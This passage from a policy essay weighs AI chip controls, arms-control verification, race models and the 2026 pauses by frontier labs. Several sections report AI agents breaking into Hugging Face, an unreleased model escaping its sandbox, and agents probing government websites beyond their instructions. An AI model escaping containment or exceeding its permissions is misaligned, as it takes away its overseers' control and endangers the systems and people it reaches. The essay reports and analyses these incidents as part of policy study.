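It also compares only models that companies have released. In December, Anthropic published results for three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model was clearly better than Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A criminal would mainly care how his model compares with the ones defenders can use, but a general in Beijing would also want to know about American companies' unreleased models.

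A lag of four months is shorter than the eight months expected from a tenfold shortage of compute. Epoch AI's spending figures suggest that some Chinese developers face a shortage at least that large, though a company's total spending does not reliably show what it spends on one model. Chinese developers may use their chips more efficiently. Distillation may also have helped, since a developer that trains on a stronger model's answers gets some benefit from research it did not pay for. A leader that sells access to its models around the world can therefore weaken its own chip controls.

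American companies have become better at preventing distillation. The Business Times reports that this has delayed GLM-5.5, which Z.ai had planned to release in November. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and reportedly expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes developers under pressure from both the barriers to distillation and the chip restrictions.

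If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its newest one is three months old on average, compared with six months old if it releases one a year. The longer gap between releases would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release day as before. The total lag would then be roughly seven to ten months, close to the nine-month warning that Ahmed reported.

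These reports rely mostly on unnamed sources, and the rule is too new for its effect to have been measured. Z.ai has also begun to adapt. In late November it released GLM-5.4, which it says can match models three or four times its size because of a better design. A shortage of chips gives engineers a strong reason to look for such designs, which remain useful when more chips arrive.

A terrorist group may face a much shorter delay than a state. The group does not have to wait 2.6 years for training costs to fall to $1 million if a Chinese company pays to train the model and publishes the weights after six months. Chip controls can delay that release, but they have no effect once the group has downloaded the model.

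### Inspections that reveal too much

A restriction might last longer if the United States and China both agreed to it, but each would have to check that the other was complying. The Soviet Union cheated on the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that countries often refuse inspections because what inspectors need to see to reassure the other side may also help it win a war.

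Suppose a country that cheats has a one in five chance of getting a secret weapon each year. The weapon would be worth 100 to it and the attempt costs 5, so cheating gains it 15 on average before any penalty. If the other side finds out, it withdraws rewards worth 40. A finished weapon always becomes known, and spies have a one in ten chance of noticing an unfinished one. The chance of discovery is therefore 28%, which makes the expected loss about 11, so the country cheats. If inspectors would notice an unfinished weapon half the time, the chance of discovery rises to 60% and the expected loss to 24, so the country keeps its promise.

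But inspections can also give the country that sends the inspectors a reason to break the agreement. Suppose the agreement is worth 50 to that country and an attack on the other country would be worth 40. If the inspectors learn the locations of command posts and air defences, an attack might be worth 60, which is more than the agreement. The other country, expecting this, will not let the inspectors in.

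Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three different periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Its secrecy helped bring about the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspections would reveal how weak its forces were, while France would not accept limits without inspections. The naval powers did limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered weapons that each could monitor from outside the other's territory.

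The same problem would arise in a data centre. An inspector who looked closely enough to find a forbidden training run might also see the model's weights and the developer's methods and customer data. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to threaten each other's data centres with sabotage, which would make the problem worse. If China expects the United States to attack a data centre in a crisis, it will be reluctant to show American engineers how the cooling system works.

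In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that rivals sometimes accept intensive inspections when social unrest or a change of leader makes the other side's intentions less certain. A country that had expected to be cheated may then decide an agreement is worth the risk. If so, the chance of an AI agreement may depend partly on political events unrelated to AI.

### Counting chips

Large AI projects should be easier to find than biological weapons. A germ weapons plant can look like a brewery or a vaccine factory, and the organisms grow from a tiny sample. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city and gives off heat that satellites can detect. The most advanced chips come from very few factories, so inspectors could count them as they leave, much as they could count battleships, and doing so would reveal few military secrets.

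The United States has some experience of this through its export licences. For sales of H200-class chips to China, BIS requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the country and confirm that the chips are what the exporter claims. The exporter must also list remote users in China and several other countries. But a government can refuse a licence to an uncooperative buyer, which it cannot do to an equal partner in a treaty, and China would want similar checks on American companies.

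Chips that transmit their location could help inspectors find smuggled ones. Under other proposals, each chip would record its work so that inspectors could confirm how much training it had done without seeing the model. Rival governments have not yet tried such a system with each other. A country that owns the chips can open them and has strong reason to look for a way to falsify the record. Inspectors would also miss chips that the country had hidden before the agreement or made in a secret factory.

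Inspectors could know exactly how many chips a building holds and still not know what they are being used for, because the same chips can be used to train a model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon.

Falling costs make restrictions harder to maintain. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and often far fewer, according to 机器之心. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 20,000 H100s five months. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could get the same result two years later with about 560 chips. The developer could hide that many chips in an ordinary office building, and the number is below the limit in the November rule.

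An agreement could limit what a model can do instead of how many chips train it. In November, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A developer would not cross a limit until it understood and could monitor its models well enough. Unlike limits on chips, these limits would not loosen as methods improved. But Kaplan notes that the measure does not depend on the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A developer could stay within the limit and still make its model much more dangerous.

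The proposal has already led two rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, to give up a little secrecy to make an agreement possible. Both published their loss curves, which companies had usually guarded closely because they show competitors how fast a laboratory is improving. However, the companies reported these figures themselves, and an inspector would need access to the models to check them.

### When an enforcer keeps quiet

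Even a country that detects cheating may decide not to tell anyone, because revealing a violation can weaken other countries' willingness to obey. Carnegie and Carson identified this problem, and Coe and Vaynman compare it with their own. A country that learns its neighbour is building a bomb may feel it needs one too. More distant countries may conclude that many governments break the rules and that the penalty is small.

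The United States kept quiet about Israel's nuclear weapons for this reason. By 1969 it had concluded that Israel had a bomb and would not give it up, and officials worried that Arab countries would seek their own or ask for Soviet protection. Henry Kissinger wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September, Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the weapons secret.

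Secrecy about another country's nuclear programme made sense for Washington mainly when it doubted it could stop the programme and thought other countries were likely to copy it. In 1975 it told other governments what it knew about South Korea's plans because it expected pressure to work. It doubted it could stop Brazil's programme, but was open about it because it saw little danger that other countries would follow.

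NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to expose violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. That may be true of some treaties, but in the nuclear cases, officials seem to have chosen between secrecy and publicity according to what each was likely to achieve.

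An AI agreement would create the same temptation. Suppose the United States discovered that a Chinese developer had secretly broken a limit on training and that Beijing would not stop it. If Washington made this public, American companies would demand to be released from the limit. Washington might therefore prefer to protest privately and preserve the agreement. But once people know that an enforcer sometimes hides violations, they can no longer take its silence as evidence of compliance. An international inspectorate that had to publish its findings would be more believable, though it might cause the agreement to collapse sooner.

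### The value of a delay that nobody uses

A delay has some value even if nobody uses the extra time. If a capability would cause 10 units of harm a month once criminals could get it, holding it back for six months prevents 60 units of harm. After that, the harm begins and continues at 10 units a month.

Now suppose defenders spend those six months repairing software and screening DNA orders, and their work halves the harm. That prevents 5 units of harm a month for as long as the defences hold, so after a year it has prevented as much as the delay did. In this example, a government that only restricts the capability prevents just the 60 units from the delay.

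Delay may be more valuable in itself for an engineered epidemic, because one attack might kill millions of people and is less likely in each month without the capability. But if the chance of an attack later returns to what it would have been, the delay postpones most of the danger without removing it.

A delay that nobody uses to improve safety is more useful to a leader that mainly wants to stay ahead. If that leader can keep a rival's compute at a tenth of its own, it may stay eight months ahead for years without making anyone safer. The leader can use those months to test its models more carefully, but it can also use them to build stronger ones.

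## Does holding others back make the leader more careful?

Restrictions on followers reduce misuse by followers, whatever the leader does with its own models, because people cannot misuse models they do not have. The restrictions do much less to prevent accidents with the leader's models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 belonged to OpenAI, and no chip control or limit on open weights would have stopped them. Holding others back makes such an accident less likely only if the leader uses its lead to improve safety, for example by testing a model for three more months because nobody is close behind.

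### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a simple model of this choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

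A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 minus its enmity. Enmity is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins, and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 1 and the follower 0.8, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.6, its score is 0.4. The follower can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. It then has almost a 40% chance of a success worth 1, or just under 0.4 on average. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, or 0.3 on average. The follower therefore cuts its safety, and the leader has to cut its own too.

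This continues until the leader's safety falls to 0.4. To win, the follower would now have to cut its own safety below 0.2, but it can get an expected payoff of 0.2 by letting the leader win. So it stops competing, and the leader wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

The leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.5 and a restriction widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.8 and the risk of disaster falls to 20%. At a gap of 0.5, safety reaches its maximum, and a larger lead makes no difference.

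The model therefore gives some support to holding rivals back, but export controls can also change enmity. If they widen the gap from 0.2 to 0.4 and raise enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety stays at 0.4.

It also matters which rival the restriction holds back. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1, the runner-up 0.95 and a third team 0.6. The leader's safety is only 0.1, so the risk of disaster is 90%, and pushing the third team down to 0.3 does not change that. But if the top two merged, their nearest rival would be 0.4 behind and the risk would fall to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues thought encouraging teams to merge was the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

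Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, and they are close together at the front of AI development. Chip controls that slow Chinese developers therefore give the two companies more room to be careful only if they also stop racing each other.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and an upper limit, *µ*. The table uses a *µ* of 1 and an enmity, *e*, of 0.5. In the formulas, *n* is the number of teams.

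| What the teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *µ* / *en* | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | winner's capability / (*en* − *e* + 1) | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | gap between the top two / *e* | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous here, mostly because the runner-up is likely to be closer. The 0% follows from the arithmetic. If two completely safe teams know nothing about capabilities, a team that cuts its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so it gains about 0.05. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added a 10% risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by the same 0.05.

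Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information increases the danger. That is true of any knowledge compared with complete ignorance, but learning about rivals can lower or raise the risk. For the two-team case in the table, learning about rivals lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. If the upper limit is 2 instead of 1, so that skill matters more than risk-taking, learning about rivals raises the risk from 19% to 23%.

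Real AI companies know a good deal about each other from public tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic have learned more from each other's published loss curves.

### When safer technology leads to more risk

Even a leader that spends its lead on safety may not reduce the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to use a risky technology such as an AI weapon. Each state advances by chance through three levels of knowledge, and at the top level it can use the technology safely. Before then, it can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster that hurts both states.

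In one example, enmity is fairly low and one state starts a level ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time it is used, both states can hold off while one is behind. If the follower catches up, they use only the weaker version, which has a 5% chance of disaster.

Now suppose researchers reduce the risk of the powerful version to 16%. Both states then use it at every stage, and a state that switches to it from the weaker version takes about three times the risk. Further improvements do reduce the overall risk, because both states already use the powerful version at every stage and can't become less cautious. Stafford and colleagues found that safety research was more likely to backfire between mild rivals, since bitter enemies would have used the powerful version anyway.

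They also found that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A state that is almost level with the leader has reason to wait, because it may reach the safe version first, while a state with no real chance of winning gives up. The dangerous follower is a bitter rival whose weaker technology still has a decent chance of working, because it will gamble on that technology. The leader may then take more risks too, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

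Chinese developers are about four to seven months behind and could be in this dangerous position if Beijing thinks losing would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe. Pushing them further back might lead Beijing to give up or to gamble, and nobody knows which. Stafford and colleagues caution against using their results as a general guide to widening or closing gaps. They suggest that reducing enmity may work better, and in their model it never increases the risk.

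### What the models leave out

Both models have a finish line, but AI companies release new systems every few months, and a company that loses one round can win the next. Both also leave out the possibility that the leader's restrictions make its rival more hostile. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues also simplify by assuming a disaster hurts every team equally. In practice, a company whose system causes harm may face lawsuits that its competitors escape, which gives it an extra reason to be careful.

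I think the Armstrong model's most important omission is that a leader can use its lead for things other than safety. In the model, winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly, so the leader turns all of its spare advantage into precautions. A real company can use a bigger lead to charge higher prices or sign up more customers, and a state can use it to build better weapons. If the leader values an extra month of lead more than a month of testing, it will keep the lead.

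Stafford and colleagues mention a case from the Second World War that shows how little a leader may slow down after a rival's defeat. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. His calculations were flawed, but physicists went on worrying until the first test in July 1945. The United States had hurried partly because it feared a German bomb. Germany surrendered in May, but the Americans still tested theirs two months later. They were still at war with Japan, which gave them another reason to hurry.

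### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was pausing some of its frontier training. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test models, and that the company had moved resources towards safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry. He thought companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such incidents.

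Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites, and within hours it announced another pause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 28 September OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

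Training resumed on 1 October. In November OpenAI described some of the new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its frontier training no longer has live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Adler had found controls of this kind missing. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing a frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It admitted that it still only aspired to make such documents as rigorous as those in aviation.

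These pauses are poor evidence that a lead makes a company more careful, because OpenAI did not have much of a lead. When it paused, its accidents had become public and lawmakers were pressing the industry to slow down. But the pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the race models, since a company with a close rival stopped some of its training twice. OpenAI did not fall far behind, and by 17 November its GPT-6.2 Astra was second in the Artificial Analysis ranking.

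### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic more plausibly used a lead to slow down, because its public model was first in that ranking when it announced its delay on 30 November. It put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if the company was not satisfied by January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to alignment projects, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

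Anthropic also restricted the use of models it had already trained. It paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse, were not good enough. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it improved monitoring. Anthropic therefore restrained itself as well as denying access to others, because it too went without some of the model's benefits.

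Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve the next one is also a form of self-restraint. The company calls the wait an experiment, and Amodei said it could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, points out that Anthropic has not stopped the rest of its research, and thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

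The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept it up while AI took over AI research. Lifland's group estimates that it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. That paper used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the two results are not independent. Both delays are small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

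In his September essay, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock estimate that even the 60-day wait would provide only about four months. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared the industry to a car driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and said Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. He changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

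These estimates measure when dangerous capabilities will arrive, not how safe they will be. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its model weights from theft, the benefit could be much larger than two or three days of delay. But if it had no pretraining run ready to start in November, it may have given up very little. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick.

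### The argument over stopping alone

Twelve days before Amodei's announcement, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement mainly accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

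The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Since 2023, the company's policy had been to stop training stronger models if its safety measures could not keep up. Without that commitment, Anthropic can still delay a model, as it did in November, but it can also choose not to when a competitor is close. The critics have a good point, because a promise to stop matters most when a company has a lot to lose by stopping.

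The companies reply that if one careful developer stops, less careful ones take the lead. According to Fudan University's summary, an Anthropic report argued that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without making the world safer. The report instead proposed a pause by the leading laboratories in several countries, with effective verification. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to make a joint slowdown possible.

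Some outsiders doubt Anthropic's sincerity. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, thinks Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead". Amodei wrote that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

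Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated the companies' argument with numbers. If a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if it moves fast itself, but only a 60% chance if someone else wins the race, it would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely.

But suppose the chance rises to 90% if everyone slows down. A company that cared only about a good outcome would slow down once it was sure its rivals would too, because 90% is better than 80%. A company would keep racing only if it valued winning itself more than those ten percentage points. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. On these numbers, that is true only of companies that value winning for its own sake. Companies that care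 only about the outcome mainly need a way to trust each other to slow down.

The problem with the 80% and the 60% is that each company supplies its own figures. OpenAI's managers may believe the same thing with the names reversed, and at most one company can be right.

Fear of a catastrophe may not slow the AI race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that competitors will deploy early if coming second is bad enough, however large the shared disaster would be. Investors usually wait when a mistake would be expensive, but waiting doesn't protect a company from a disaster its rival causes.

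Amodei also defends Anthropic's lead by arguing that it improves other companies' behaviour, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, when it could set a good example from second place.

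### Leads that provoke or tempt

A lead may also be too short to provide the safety its defenders want. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, so even a company that used its entire lead for safety work would run out of time. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

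A longer lead might give the leader more time, but trying to get one can make rivals hurry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, which weakens the self-interested case for racing. A rival that had been content to follow may start spending heavily or resort to sabotage.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that a temporary lead can also give a state a reason to take more risks while it lasts. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model takes fewer risks because it knows that it has won, but a leader that expects others to catch up within months may want to use its advantage before it disappears. Short-lived restrictions could therefore make the leader less careful than it would be with a secure lead.

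### How to tell whether a leader is spending its lead

If companies behave like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, their caution should grow with their lead. The November chip rule may test this. If it sets Chinese developers back by several months, an American company that has cited China as its reason for hurrying should be able to slow down. Anthropic, for example, could extend its 14-day wait towards the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. If it keeps the wait at 14 days, either China was not the main reason for hurrying or Anthropic is more worried about OpenAI.

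A company's records would be better evidence of how careful it is than its announcements. Moving 100 people to alignment work is a bigger change in a research staff of 500 than in one of 5,000, and it matters whether they are still doing that work a year later. If the company regularly published the share of its computing power that goes to safety research, it would have a harder time cutting that share quietly.

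It would also help if companies said in advance what would end a pause. OpenAI's promise to wait until it was "confident" left the decision to OpenAI. If a company had named the tests its model must pass, it would find it harder to respond to a competitor's impressive release by restarting early.

Outside evaluators could check some of this. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture the access it promised in September. METR had already estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI helped. If METR repeated the study in 2027 and found that the pace had fallen while Anthropic was still ahead, that would be good evidence that the company had given up some speed.

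Evidence may come sooner, in January, when Anthropic decides whether to extend its delay. A second delay would be more convincing than the first, especially if OpenAI had begun training a stronger model in the meantime.

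## How to tell a safety measure from a grab for power

A second delay would still not reveal why Anthropic slowed down. Motives are hard to establish even with excellent records. Historians have the minutes of Nixon's meeting on biological weapons but still cannot be sure how much the fear of cheap weapons influenced him. Most leaders also have several motives at once. Judging a restriction by features anyone can see is more practical.

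Six questions help distinguish a safety measure from a grab for power. Does the measure bind the leader? Does it target a named danger? Can outsiders check it? Do the people it restricts get something in return? Does someone other than the leader make the decisions? Does it expire or come up for review? Each question would have helped an observer in at least one of the earlier cases but misled them in another.

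### Learning from the earlier cases

A rule can bind the leading power on paper but change almost nothing it does. Britain, for example, gave up privateers in 1856, when it hardly needed them. It therefore helps to ask what the leader will have to stop doing, though the answer can mislead. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the superpowers keep their arsenals, but it probably left fewer countries with the bomb. A measure that binds only others can still protect the world from them, though not from the leader.

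When the American government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, it gave a specific reason, a jailbreak, so Alex Stamos could look at the evidence and argue that other public models posed the same risks. He could not have done this if officials had mentioned only national security. But leaders can name a danger that does not exist, as the American and British governments did in 2003 when they invaded Iraq over weapons it no longer had. They can also define a real danger so narrowly that the rule hardly ever applies. Anthropic's leaked bill came close to doing this by setting high thresholds for damage and deaths.

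The argument for outside checks is that a country can sign an agreement and secretly break it, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention for about two decades. But checks can be falsely reassuring, because inspectors check what they can count. After the main naval powers limited battleships in 1922, they competed in building cruisers instead. An agreement to limit chips might similarly push developers to put more effort into algorithms. A country that refuses inspections isn't necessarily guilty, either, since Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s when it had nothing left to hide.

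Offering compensation is a sign that a leader has at least noticed what it is asking others to give up. In the 1968 treaty, the nuclear powers promised civilian technology and disarmament, but they delivered only the technology. Compensation can also spread the danger it is meant to contain, as it did when India used imported civilian technology for its 1974 nuclear test. And countries with more bargaining power tend to get more compensation. South Korea got a promise that American troops would stay, while Senegal had little to bargain with because it had little use for a bomb.

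In September, OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was "confident", which only OpenAI could judge. This shows why it matters who decides. But an outside authority is not always better. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, a government agency, protected the established airlines. An outside authority may also want the capability for itself. The NSA, whose director chooses the models for the government's voluntary testing scheme, reportedly uses Mythos for its own hacking.

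Review dates give weaker parties a chance to bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons lost that chance in 1995, when they agreed to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanently. However, a ban on biological weapons would be worse if it lapsed every ten years, and a leading power can use an expiry date to escape a promise it no longer likes. For permanent dangers, regular review is therefore safer than automatic expiry.

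None of these questions measures how much good a restriction does. Jake Gold's proposed law on open weights, for example, would hurt Anthropic badly and might still make the world more dangerous.

DuPont also backed a restriction that suited its business, and the restriction worked. In the 1980s it was the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. It came to support international limits in 1986, when it was better placed than most of its competitors to sell the more expensive substitutes. This looks much like raising rivals' costs. But the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments ended almost all production of CFCs, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering, which will spare many people skin cancer. The treaty also does well on most of the six questions. For example, it gave poorer countries ten extra years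 to comply, and its members later set up a fund to help them. It also required governments to review the limits regularly as the science improved.

### Can a leader prove that it will hold back?

A leading AI power might hope to show good intentions by making sacrifices. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explain why this can fail. They ask how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to overwhelm them, which they call "trampling". A rival might fear that AI would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could get its way in everything and stay ahead indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that such a lead is possible. But a rival that believed it was might start a war to prevent it, which gives the United States a selfish reason to reassure its rivals.

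They use "restraint" to mean limits on how the United States would use its AI. It would still build the most powerful systems it could, but would commit not to threaten other countries' survival with them.

Their model is easier to follow with some invented numbers. Suppose trampling its rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. Each side would lose 30 in a preventive war, and the rival would lose 80 if America trampled it. The rival cannot tell which kind of government it faces. It will attack if it thinks the chance of an aggressive one is above 37.5%, because it then expects to lose more than 30 by waiting.

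Now suppose the American government can spend 20 on a gesture of goodwill that prevents the war. A restrained government would spend it, because 20 is less than 30. An aggressive government would too, because it would still come out 80 ahead after trampling its rival, so the rival learns nothing from the gesture. If the gesture required 50, only the aggressive government would make it. Patell and Guest conclude that spending which doesn't depend on what a government does later is a poor way to demonstrate restraint.

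A penalty works better if it applies only when the government breaks its promise. Even an aggressive government would lose by trampling a rival if doing so brought a penalty of 110. But a penalty that large would be hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and other countries would have little leverage over a state that no longer needed them.

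Patell and Guest discuss several ways to make the promise more believable. Three of them show the range.

- **Model specifications** are documents in which developers describe how a model should behave. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into them, so that its models would refuse to help with trampling. But training does not reliably make models refuse, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo it. The rival would also have to be sure that America had no other powerful model in a secret data centre.
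- **Escrow** would place something valuable with a third party, which could keep or destroy it if America broke its word. America could, for instance, put a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and go on using them remotely. But if AI made America much richer, it might hardly miss the chips. It might also be strong enough to take them back by force.
- **Active shields** are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. For these to reassure a rival, they would have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, and the rival would have to know that nobody could remove the limits. The two sides would also struggle to agree on what counts as an attack, since each would favour a definition that it privately knew how to fake. A weapon that shuts down when it crosses a border would be simpler, because it only has to work out where it is.

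Patell and Guest admit that the escrow and the shields are far from anything Washington would accept today. They are more hopeful about cases where the rival is unsure what America can or will do. Suppose the rival sees a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that America would get one if so, and a 60% chance that America would then use it for trampling. The overall chance of trampling is about 22%, well below the 37.5% at which the rival attacks. Modest steps, such as requiring the president to consult Congress before any first strike, might then be enough to keep the peace. But some steps could backfire. Beijing might take a new rule on AI weapons as a sign that America expects to have such weapons soon.

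The main lesson for judging other restrictions is that a leader's sacrifice is better evidence if the leader would lose something by going back on its word. A company that pays for an audit has spent the money whatever the audit finds, but if it would lose its licence by failing, it has a continuing reason to comply.

### Four measures from 2026

The table applies the six questions to the accord AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September, a standards body three of them plan to set up, the industry's request for an antitrust waiver, and the Paris Call of 9 November. A dash means the answer is not yet clear.

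| Question | White House accord | Planned standards body | Antitrust waiver | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bind the leader? | Only by a voluntary promise | Its founders, once it exists | No, it would free companies to agree on limits | It commits Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but not the US, China, Google or Meta |
| Does it name a danger? | Partly: AI getting into computer systems without permission | — | — | Yes: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control |
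| Can outsiders check it? | An external auditor reports to a committee of each company's board | It would certify outside auditors | — | Signatories promise independent evaluation and some published results |
| Do those restricted get something? | It restricts only the signatories | — | — | Shared testing tools and results |
| Does someone else decide? | No, though Trump planned a committee of about ten people | No, the industry would run it | The government would grant it | National authorities, where they have set standards |
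| Does it expire or come up for review? | — | — | — | — |

#### The White House accord

Trump signed the accord with the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI. Each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies also agreed to guard against unintended access to computer systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*), a sensible choice after the summer's break-ins by AI agents.

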